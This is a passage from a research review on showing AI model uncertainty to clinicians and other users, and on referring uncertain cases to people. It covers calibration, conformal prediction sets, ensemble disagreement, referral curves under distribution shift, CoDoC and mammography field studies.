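Agreement can be related to accuracy exactly when a question has two possible answers. If the model is right on a share p of the questions, and people accept its right answers at a rate a_right and its wrong answers at a rate a_wrong, then

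accuracy = p · a_right + (1 − p) · (1 − a_wrong)

Suppose showing a model's uncertainty makes people accept its answers 6 percentage points more often, whether the answers are right or wrong. If the model is right half the time, people's accuracy does not change. If it is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by 4.8 points, although the display has not helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to report agreement with right and wrong answers separately to find out whether people used the uncertainty.

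People's confidence and accuracy can also change independently. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles first on their own, then after seeing a model's answer, and then after also seeing an explanation for it. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but not their average confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. Adding the explanation raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

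### Clinicians

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest improvement in medical decisions, but showing uncertainty may have had nothing to do with it. Four radiologists classified 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant from cropped mammograms, without any patient information. Biopsies had already established the right answers. The radiologists classified the images twice without help, six weeks apart. Directly after the second time, they saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced a neural network, then the network's prediction with a percentage for its certainty, and they could change their answer at each step. The percentage was the probability that a single network assigned to the class it predicted.

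The radiologists' accuracy was 75.0% without help, 75.3% with the heatmap and 77.8% with all three kinds of information. The network's sensitivity and specificity imply that it was about 73% accurate on its own, so the radiologists did better with its help than either did alone. On average, each radiologist changed about 21 answers, and 64% of the changes were correct, for a net gain of about six correct answers out of 200 lesions.

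All four radiologists said the network's certainty affected their trust in its predictions. They reported that a certainty of 70–80%, combined with a plausible heatmap, led them to reconsider their own answer. But the prediction and its certainty always appeared together, and always after the heatmap, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of showing the certainty. The prediction alone might have produced the same gain. The experiment also had no comparison group that only looked at the images again.

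Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested many more people and showed them the prediction before its certainty. They asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in three phases, first without help, then with a model's diagnosis, and finally with its reasons and confidence as well. The confidence came from a single network, after temperature scaling.

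The clinicians' balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the model's diagnosis. Adding the model's reasons and confidence raised it only to 73.2%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The model alone had scored 81% on its test images. People helped by a model can therefore do better than they would alone but still worse than the model.

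Chanda and colleagues also checked whether the clinicians' own confidence followed the model's. In the third phase, the clinicians' average confidence was 7.82 when the model was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain. In the second phase, when they couldn't see the model's confidence, their averages for the same two groups of images were 7.54 and 7.47. Seeing the model's confidence may have widened the gap by only 0.06 points. Trust in the model's diagnosis, on a ten-point scale, was 6.95 when the model was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain.

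Yet the clinicians' overall trust and confidence were 17.5% and 12% higher, respectively, in the third phase than in the second. They also accepted 67.9% of the model's wrong diagnoses, up from 63%, though this rise could be due to chance. They did not become more selective about when to trust the system. The third condition failed here, since temperature scaling should have made the displayed confidence reasonably accurate.

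The one study with uncertainty from several networks did not measure the accuracy of decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), Duan, Wang and colleagues asked nine physicians to review a model's outlines of infected areas on 30 spinal MRI scans. Each physician saw half of the scans with a coloured uncertainty map and half without. According to the methods section, 150 predictions were averaged for each scan, 30 dropout passes from each of five cross-validation networks, but a note to one table mentions only the dropout passes. The map showed the entropy of the predictions, so it combined the uncertainty within each prediction with the disagreement between them.

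| Average per scan | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outline (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

The map did not change the outlines, so the rise in quality ratings reflects a change in the physicians' opinion of the outlines. The shorter review time could mean that the physicians found the doubtful areas sooner, or that they looked less carefully at everything else. Duan and colleagues did not test whether physicians noticed more errors or would have planned better operations.

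The map's uncertainty correlated strongly with the rate of wrong pixels, and the map highlighted the area of error in four of the five clearest failures. However, the study reports only physicians' average trust, not whether their trust fell on those five scans. Trust rose by 0.9 points among the least experienced physicians and by 0.4 among the most experienced. The researchers describe the less experienced group as benefiting most, but these physicians may also be the least able to notice an error that the map misses.

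### Understanding the display

Even professionals can misread a simple display of uncertainty. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job, in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. Each used three versions of a system that forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent. One version showed only the forecast. Another added a shaded band that should contain the true value 95% of the time, and the last also compared the previous month's forecasts with what had happened.

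The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit their questions, so the experiment tests whether people understand uncertainty, not whether a model's uncertainty is any good. The comprehension scores below run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed days and wrongly chosen ones.

| | Forecast only | With band | With band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
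| Finding the least uncertain days for care demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Finding the most uncertain days for absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in decisions (1–7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

The staff almost always found the days that needed action. However, they often could not tell where the forecast was most or least certain, even though an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty. Adding the band significantly reduced their confidence but did not significantly change their scores on the three questions that appeared in every version. If people become less confident in general without knowing which forecasts to doubt, the display does not help them decide when to override the model.

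Some other formats may be easier to use. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which stating the uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust how much they relied on the model. A frequency might be "right for 7 of 10 patients like this one". They also cite Prabhudesai and colleagues, who interviewed 17 lay people about predicting house prices and found that uncertainty information led them to reason more carefully. This suggests how a display could help, though more careful reasoning may not lead to better decisions.

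### More detail in language-model answers

A language model's answer can contain several claims, so a display can show uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for individual words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared these three levels of detail with a display that showed no uncertainty. Their 192 participants, who had degrees but no medical jobs, each answered eight difficult medical questions. The researchers chose four right and four wrong answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model released in 2024. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept an answer.

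The uncertainty figures for words came from the probability the model assigned to each word as it generated the answer. For reasoning steps and whole answers, the researchers prompted the model for its uncertainty as a percentage. The table shows estimated averages for each group of 48 people.

| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
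|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Highlighting uncertain words significantly raised people's agreement with the model, from 67.4% to 73.0%. But they accepted about 6 percentage points more of both the right answers and the wrong ones. Since there were equal numbers of each, their accuracy hardly changed.

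Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step did not change people's agreement with the model, but they checked its answers less. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram of reasoning steps was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. Checking less would save time if the uncertainty figures were reliable, but half the answers in this study were wrong, and the people who checked less were also less confident in their own answers. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

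The signals may have been too poor to help anyone. A word's probability depends on the model's choice of wording as well as on what it has learned about the facts. A model may split probability between "doctor" and "physician", yet assign a probability close to 1 to each word of a false claim. The researchers deliberately kept typical signals, including overconfident ones, to test the kind of display people are likely to meet. The experiment therefore shows that adding detail to such a signal can change behaviour without improving decisions, but it does not show how people would use a signal that was better at identifying errors.

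### Information that people leave unused

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues found signs that a model's probabilities contained more useful information than people used. They divided 100 people into five groups and gave each person ten visual puzzles. One group had no help, and the other four saw a model's answers, alone or with further information. In each of those four groups, the model was right on six of the ten puzzles.

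People without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the groups with help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the model's probability for each possible answer, which came from a single network, scored highest. But it did not score significantly higher than the other groups with help, and it would have scored 60% by accepting every answer the model gave.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened under a rule that used the model's answer if the model's highest probability was well above its second highest, and otherwise kept the person's answer.

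| | People who saw the probabilities | Rule applied to their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's right answers | 75.8% | 95.0% |
| Replaced its wrong answers with right ones | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 60.5% | 69.5% |

The rule was slightly worse than people at correcting the model's mistakes, but it did better overall because it rarely rejected a right answer. People who use uncertainty poorly may therefore be overruling the model when its high confidence is justified, as well as accepting its errors. The 69.5% may be too optimistic, because the researchers devised the comparison afterwards and applied the rule to answers they already had.

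The result for probabilities also depended on the task. In a third experiment, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from a law-school admission test, with help from a language model that was again right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its probabilities scored 47.0%. Both groups would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. People who read the model's written explanations scored 72.5%. An explanation gives people logical steps to check, which a probability does not. Each group had only 20 people, so either experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from probabilities.

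### Choosing from a prediction set

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers to choose from, which takes less interpretation than a probability. A larger set indicates more uncertainty. Someone who can't name the breed of a dog in a photograph may still be able to pick it from three candidates. They can apply their own knowledge directly, without having to decide how much an 80% probability should count.

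*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with a preregistered analysis. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. The advantage must therefore come from varying the size of the set with the difficulty of the case. This is some of the best evidence that people can benefit from case-by-case uncertainty, but the tasks were everyday ones such as labelling images, and the participants were not specialists making high-stakes decisions.

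*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results from an online experiment. For easy images, prediction sets were no better than the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers, and were sometimes worse. They were more helpful for images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. But the coverage guarantee does not apply to such images, so a small set may leave out the right answer without warning.

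In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) found that people did better when they had to choose an answer from the prediction set than when they could also choose one outside it. This fits the puzzle results, where people would have scored higher if a rule had overridden their answers whenever the model's confidence was clearly high. Restricting people's choices this way would be harder to justify in medicine, where a doctor may know that the right diagnosis is missing from the set.

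### Why better calibration may not give better decisions

Calibration measures how closely a model's probabilities match outcomes, but a decision also depends on how a person combines those probabilities with their own opinion. If people give the model too little weight, uncalibrated probabilities can lead to better decisions than calibrated ones. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who found that people's decisions could become more accurate when the model's advice expressed more certainty than it should.

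For example, suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia, the model estimates 65%, and the doctor averages the two. The average is 47.5%, so the doctor decides against pneumonia. If the display exaggerates the model's 65% to 80%, the average rises to 55% and the doctor decides in favor of pneumonia. If 60% of such patients do have pneumonia, the exaggerated figure leads to the right decision more often. But a doctor who took the 80% literally would overestimate the risk, and exaggeration also makes people accept more of the model's mistakes.

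Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, describe an earlier proof by two of them that an expert, such as a doctor, who sensibly trusts a calibrated model more when it is more confident may still never reach the best possible decisions. An invented example with 200 patients shows how this can happen.

| | Model says 40% | Model says 60% |
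|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts the disease | 5 of 50 have it | 40 of 50 have it |
| Doctor suspects the disease | 35 of 50 have it | 20 of 50 have it |
| All patients | 40 of 100 have it | 60 of 100 have it |

The bottom row shows that the model is perfectly calibrated. But among patients the doctor suspects of having the disease, 70% have it when the model gives a probability of 40%, and only 40% have it when the model gives 60%. This could happen if a misleading shadow on a scan often raises both the doctor's suspicion and the model's probability, and if a doctor who is suspicious despite a low probability usually knows something from the patient's history.

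Suppose the doctor should treat anyone who is more likely than not to have the disease. The best decisions would then be right for 150 of the 200 patients, but the doctor would have to treat suspected cases when the model's probability is 40% and leave them untreated when it is 60%. Hardly anyone would use the model that way. A doctor who always takes a higher probability from the model as a stronger reason to treat can be right for at most 140.

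The theory calls the doctor's and the model's confidence *aligned* if such reversals never occur. Let h be the doctor's confidence that the patient has the disease before seeing the model's output, and b the model's. Perfect alignment means that

P(disease | h, b) ≤ P(disease | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

When this holds, the best rule is for the doctor to treat the patient if the model's probability is above a threshold that depends on the doctor's own confidence. A doctor who already suspects the disease might treat above 20%, and one who doubts it only above 70%. The thresholds also depend on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing the disease is four times as harmful as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of disease, given both the doctor's judgment and the model's probability, is above 20%.

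Corvelo Benz and colleagues then ask how hard it is to learn the best rule from experience. They measure *regret*, the total benefit lost over T decisions compared with always following that rule. If people use |H| levels of confidence and the model uses |B|, the regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

√(|H| · |B| · T)

Under perfect alignment, a learning algorithm can keep it to the order of

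√(|H| · T · log T)

which no longer depends on |B|. With five levels for the doctor and 100 for the model, someone who can't assume alignment has 500 combinations to learn about, whereas someone who can needs only five thresholds. The result assumes that the doctor finds out the right answer after every decision, which often doesn't happen in medicine. It also describes an algorithm, and people may learn differently.

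The researchers report earlier evidence that people make better assisted decisions when alignment is closer, but this evidence is correlational. The theory also covers only a single confidence figure from the model. If a display also showed an ensemble's disagreement at ten levels, the 500 combinations would become 5,000. The extra signal could therefore make good decisions harder to learn, even if it were useful.

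People may also need a different signal for learning than for deciding. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a *blast*, an immature cell that indicates cancer when present in large numbers. They first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each one. Then they judged another 100 and saw the prediction of a single network, which was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged 180 images without help.

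Each group of 100 people saw a different version of the network's predictions. One group saw the original probabilities, which were underconfident given the network's accuracy because the researchers had trained it on human probability judgements. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and the last saw only the predicted class. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency.

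| Version of the predictions | The network's calibration error | Change in people's calibration error | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.036 | −0.020 | +3.8 points |
| Recalibrated | 0.005 | about 0 | +3.0 points |
| Class only | – | about 0 | +2.6 points |

Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their error fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, or from a typical gap of about 25 percentage points to about 20. The differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance.

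This happened because the novices were right only about 70% of the time, but gave probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90% on almost half the images. The recalibrated network gave such extreme probabilities on more than 80% of images, which was appropriate for the network but a bad example for people who were wrong far more often. People who saw the cautious version became less certain in general but did not learn which cells were difficult, and their ability to tell blasts from other cells improved no more than the other groups' did.

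This result is compatible with the one from Vodrahalli and colleagues, because more extreme probabilities can help people who decide with the model's advice in front of them, while more cautious ones can help people who will later have to judge without it. Neither result justifies hiding the model's real probabilities from users, and the 2026 paper argues that any altered version needs a clear label. The finding also suggests an experiment with ensembles. Averaging the members' predictions lowers their confidence, so training with an ensemble that has not been recalibrated might help overconfident beginners learn to judge without it.

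### A trial for ensemble disagreement

Before testing clinicians, researchers should check whether disagreement identifies errors that the averaged probability misses. Abe and colleagues' results suggest that it may add little on shifted images, and if it adds nothing on the scans in the trial, showing it can't help clinicians spot the model's mistakes. Researchers should also measure clinicians' unaided accuracy on the scans with the highest disagreement. If the clinicians do no better than the ensemble on those scans, the fourth condition fails.

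If both checks succeed, every clinician in the trial should see the same class prediction from the same ensemble for a given scan. Chance would decide which of these displays accompanies it:

- the predicted class alone
- the class and the averaged probability
- the class, the averaged probability and the true disagreement
- the class, the averaged probability and a disagreement figure from another scan with a similar averaged probability

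Comparing the second and third displays would show how adding disagreement affects decisions. The fourth is a placebo with wrong figures, which the researchers would have to explain to the clinicians after the trial. If the wrong figures helped as much as the true ones, the benefit would come from making people more careful in general. Another group could see disagreement from a hypernetwork's members beside the same class and probability, so any difference in decisions would come from the disagreement figure and not from a more accurate prediction.

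The main outcome should be how often clinicians decide correctly, with more serious errors counting for more. The researchers should also report how often clinicians accepted right and wrong predictions under each display. The scans need to include some from another hospital, and a realistic share on which the ensemble's members make the same error. Without these scans, a trial could make disagreement look like a safe guide, because it would omit the cases where low disagreement is falsely reassuring.

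Such a trial would have to be large. Researchers would need roughly 3,100 independent decisions for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 75% to 78%, about the size of the gain among the four radiologists. Decisions by the same clinician or about the same scan are not independent, which changes the number required, although comparing each clinician with themselves can make the trial more efficient. The spinal study had 135 reviews for each display, enough to detect a clear change in trust but far too few to detect a three-point difference in decision accuracy.

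## Whether sending uncertain cases to a person makes a system safer

Showing people a model's uncertainty has rarely improved their decisions, but an organisation can also use the uncertainty to divide the work, letting the model decide the cases it is confident about and sending the rest to a person. Advocates of referral argue that it reserves experts' time for the cases most likely to go wrong, and that nobody has to interpret a probability. Tests on stored medical images mostly support referral when the new images resemble the training data. The evidence is weaker under distribution shift, and little of it comes from working clinics.

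### The referral curve

To test referral on labelled data, researchers rank the cases by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain ones, and measure the model's accuracy on the rest. They repeat this for different shares of cases and plot accuracy against the share the model keeps, which gives a *referral curve*. Accuracy rises as the model keeps fewer cases if uncertainty identifies errors, but stays about the same if the system refers cases at random.

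In an invented example, a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the person who handles the referred cases gets 10% of those wrong.

| Cases referred | Model errors among them | Model's error rate on kept cases | Person's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0% | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 40 | 6.7% | 10 | 70 |
| 200 | 60 | 5.0% | 20 | 60 |
| 400 | 80 | 3.3% | 40 | 60 |
| 600 | 88 | 3.0% | 60 | 72 |

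Referring the 200 most uncertain cases to a person catches 60 errors and leaves 40 in the other 800, an error rate of 5%. With more referrals, the error rate on the remaining cases keeps falling, but beyond 400 referrals the total number of errors rises, because the person makes mistakes on cases the model would mostly have got right. The referral curve doesn't show this rise because it doesn't count the person's errors.

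The model errs on 60 of its 200 most uncertain cases, or 30%. If a person decides those cases instead and also errs on 30% of them, the system makes 100 errors in total, the same as the model alone. A person who errs more often than that makes the system less accurate than the model alone.

Suppose the hospital then buys a new scanner, and the model errs on 200 of every 1,000 cases. If the 200 most uncertain cases still include only 60 errors, the other 800 contain 140, an error rate of 17.5%. The doctors review as many cases and find as many errors as before, so they can't tell from their reviews that the error rate on the cases they don't review has more than tripled.

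### Choosing a threshold

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to use the curve. A clinic that needs 95% accuracy on the cases left to the model can look up the lowest referral rate that achieves it. A clinic whose experts can review at most 20% of patients can look up the accuracy it would get at that rate.

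Another way is to compare costs. If an error costs L and a review costs c, referral is worthwhile when

p_model × L > p_person × L + c

where p_model and p_person are the chances that the model and the person get this case wrong. If an error costs 100, a review costs 2 and the person errs on 5% of such cases, the system should refer any case on which the model's chance of error is above 7%. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

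When inputs get worse, a fixed confidence threshold can refer more cases to a person, whereas referring a fixed share of cases does not allow for this. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and asked for its confidence in each answer. With up to 18 frames from each video, a confidence threshold reduced the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4% while keeping 63.7% of the questions. With six frames, the same threshold held the error rate at about 9% but kept only 53.7% of the questions.

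When frames were missing, the fixed confidence threshold held the error rate steady by referring more questions to a person. Referring a fixed share of questions would probably have let errors increase, but an operator with a fixed threshold needs enough staff for the extra cases. Ortiz emphasises that the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9 despite the missing frames, and concludes that its confidence does not show when it lacks the information to answer, but this conclusion is stronger than an operator needs.

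### Photographs of the retina

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ran an early large test of referral in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained networks to recognise diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, in photographs, and measured uncertainty by how much the predictions varied between dropout passes. They simulated referral on stored images, and no doctor reviewed the referred ones.

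When the task was to detect even mild disease, the network was about 87% accurate on all photographs and at least 90% accurate on those left after the most uncertain 20% were referred to a doctor. Out of 100 photographs, it therefore made about 13 errors, at least 5 of them among the 20 it referred. The doctor would have to get fewer than about 5 of those 20 wrong to reduce the total number of errors.

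Uncertainty from dropout was much more useful than the probability from a single pass. For mild disease, using the single-pass probability to refer up to about 30% of cases did worse than referring at random. Dropout uncertainty also matched one sign of medical ambiguity, which was a patient having one healthy and one diseased eye. At one threshold, photographs from such patients made up nearly 20% of those referred, compared with about 8% of those kept.

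Band and colleagues extended this work to ensembles and to distribution shift, again on stored images. They trained networks on photographs from the United States and tested them on photographs from India, taken of different patients with different cameras. They ranked cases by the entropy of the averaged prediction from a three-member deep ensemble, so the test doesn't isolate disagreement among the members. The AUROC here is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher score than a healthy one.

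| Deep ensemble | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| US photographs: accuracy | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| US photographs: AUROC | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.950 |
| Indian photographs: accuracy | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Indian photographs: AUROC | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 |

Before referral, the ensemble had a higher AUROC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones, so a hospital that checked only this score would have seen no problem. With referral, the AUROC on the Indian photographs fell sharply. Band and colleagues report similar declines for most of their methods and conclude that using uncertainty to choose which of these cases to refer was no better than choosing at random.

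The accuracy figures support a milder conclusion. The ensemble got 125 of 1,000 Indian photographs wrong. Referring the most uncertain half left 38 errors in the rest, while referring a random half would have left about 62. AUROC can fall even when there are few errors. If 95 diseased eyes and 5 healthy ones remain after referral and the model gives them all the same high score, it is 95% accurate, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

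There was still a serious failure on the Indian photographs, where the ensemble seems to have been wrong more often when it was most confident. The 300 photographs on which it was most confident contained about 30 errors, or 10%. Referring 70% of the photographs instead of 50% removed the next 200, which contained only about 8 errors, or 4%. On the American photographs, the error rate was 2% among the most confident 300 and 4% among the next 200. The margins of error are about one percentage point, so the exact ratio on the Indian photographs is uncertain.

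An ensemble of variational networks did not fail this way. Its accuracy on the Indian photographs rose as it referred more cases, from 87.0% to 94.0% at 70% referral. But it had been less accurate than the deep ensemble on the American photographs, so a developer with only American data would have had no reason to choose it. Changing how an ensemble's members are trained may not help. In the organ-outlining tests by Kirscher and colleagues, neither deep ensembles nor cross-validation ensembles were consistently better under shift.

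Another kind of shift caused fewer problems. Band and colleagues trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases, and accuracy rose steadily as more cases were referred. But a single network and two of the Bayesian methods still missed many diseased eyes and assigned them low uncertainty, so a referral system would not have sent those patients to a doctor.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

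A clinic has to choose its threshold before it sees the new cases. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, point out that several earlier studies of tissue slides chose theirs after looking at the test data, which makes referral look better than it would be in use. Their own system distinguishes two types of lung cancer and sets its thresholds using only the training data:

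1. Divide each slide into small tiles and run each tile through the network 30 times with dropout.
2. Use the standard deviation of the 30 predictions as the tile's uncertainty, and discard tiles above a threshold.
3. Average the uncertainty of the remaining tiles to get the slide's uncertainty.
4. Give a diagnosis only if the slide's uncertainty is below a second threshold.

On stored slides from other institutions, the ordinary network was 85.3% accurate, while the new system was 97.5% accurate on patients with high-confidence predictions. The confidence thresholds also worked on adenocarcinomas from other organs, such as the breast and colon. The ordinary network correctly classified 76.3% of these as adenocarcinomas. The new system made high-confidence predictions for 59.4% of them, and 95.2% of those predictions were correct.

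A harder test used 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither of the two types, so either diagnosis would have been wrong. The system withheld a diagnosis on 78.5% of these slides but gave a confident one on the other 862. Referral also stopped helping when one cancer type was ten times as common as the other in the training data. This is a concern for screening, where disease is usually rare.

### Learning when the person does better

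A model's uncertainty about a case doesn't alone show whether a person would do better on it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to defer to clinicians. For each past case, it needs only the diagnostic model's confidence score, the clinician's verdict and the true diagnosis. It uses one model's score, not disagreement between ensemble members.

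Suppose 100 past scans had scores close to that of a new scan, and the model classified all of them as cancer. Ten did show cancer, and clinicians had cleared 70 of the 90 healthy patients but missed 2 of the 10 cancers. Deferring to clinicians on such scores would avoid 70 false alarms but miss 2 cancers. CoDoC makes this comparison across all scores, with a weight that sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. It also smooths the estimates, because a hospital may have very few past cancer cases with scores near a given value.

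The main test used stored mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC referred only some cases to this process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% at about the same sensitivity, and the average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. These results came from simulations that reused the radiologists' original verdicts. Radiologists might read scans differently if they received only the difficult ones, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical".

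Referral does not help every system. Dvijotham and colleagues also applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of them, but not for the two most accurate. To test whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers let CoDoC learn directly from the test answers and defer on up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, there was almost no improvement. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it introduces referral.

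The system can also adapt to a new site. The UK mammography model did worse on American patients, but CoDoC outperformed both the model and the clinicians after learning from local cases. Dvijotham and colleagues report that as few as 40 cases were enough. This is encouraging given the failures under distribution shift, but someone has to collect local cases with confirmed diagnoses.

### Confident errors and unequal groups

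No threshold on disagreement can catch an error that all the members make confidently. Defenders of referral can reply that a hospital should not rely on disagreement alone. Leibig and colleagues found that dropout uncertainty was poor at separating retinal photographs from pictures of everyday objects, but a second network trained to reconstruct the features of normal retinal images separated them well. A hospital can also have doctors check a random sample of the confident cases. If they find no errors in 300, it can be 95% sure that the error rate among confident cases is below about 1%. The hospital has to repeat this check after any change in patients or equipment.

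Referral can also help some groups of patients much more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) ran tests on five data sets, using the confidence of single networks and dropout. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed yet.

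Referral raised average accuracy on all five data sets, but often did little for the group with the lowest accuracy. On a language task, keeping half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-lowest group rose from 77% to 95%. On photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the network kept fewer cases. Here is an invented example of how that can happen, with a doctor who errs on 10% of referred cases:

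| | Group A (900 patients) | Group B (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors without referral | 45 (5%) | 40 (40%) |
| Patients referred | 170, including 35 errors | 30, including 5 errors |
| Model errors on kept patients | 10 of 730 (1.4%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| Total errors, including the doctor's | 27 (3%) | 38 (38%) |

The model makes most of its errors on group B with high confidence, so referring uncertain cases removes more right answers than wrong ones, and accuracy falls on the patients who are not referred. Jones and colleagues measured only the cases that were not referred. If we also count the doctor's decisions on referred cases, group B does slightly better than it did without referral, but group A gets nearly all the benefit.

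Jones and colleagues found that referral improved results for every group when they first trained the network to be about equally accurate on all of them. That training requires knowing each patient's group, which hospitals may not have recorded. CoDoC offers a partial alternative. Even without information about age, it deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the mammography model gave more false alarms than radiologists did. This recovered much of the lost specificity but did not match that of the radiologists.

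### Workload and time

When errors are rare, most referrals are false alarms. If a model errs on 10 of 1,000 cases and the system refers 100, the model was right on at least 90 of those. Reviewers who see this every day may start approving answers without looking closely. But where experts currently read every case, even a system that refers many correct cases reduces their work. AuntMinnieEurope's *Why radiologists and AI must work together on breast cancer screening* describes a later study led by Leibig on 1,193,197 stored mammograms. The software alone did worse than radiologists, but combining the two through referral did better than either and could have reduced the workload by up to 70%. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a similar system for staging liver disease reduced the need for radiologists by 73.7% to 92.0% on its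 test sets.

A moving car can't wait for a person to review an uncertain case, as a hospital scan can. If a distracted driver needs eight seconds to take over, a car at 110 km/h will travel about 245 metres in that time, driving itself through the scene it is uncertain about. The uncertainty estimate would have to rise well before the car reaches the danger, and an estimate computed from the current camera image may rise too late.

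The car could instead slow down or stop at the roadside, as Weiss and Tonella describe. This doesn't depend on the driver's reaction, but needless braking on a motorway is also dangerous, so a false alarm does more harm than it does in a radiology department. The medical results provide little evidence about whether drivers can take over safely.

### Results from working clinics

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports PRAIM, the largest field study of a related approach, which covered more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany. The software marked some scans as confidently normal and others as confidently suspicious, and gave no prediction on the rest. According to the review *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, the cancer detection rate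 was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI support, 17.6% higher than without it, and fewer women were called back for further tests.

This is good evidence that software which withholds uncertain predictions can work in routine screening. It does not test referral directly, because the study compared AI-supported double reading with ordinary double reading, and radiologists remained responsible for the confident cases too. The software's warnings about suspicious scans may also explain much of the gain. PRAIM did not assign women at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

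*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index* cites an interim finding from MASAI, a randomised mammography trial, that radiologists using AI detected 20% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. That comparison covers AI support as a whole, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty estimates helped.

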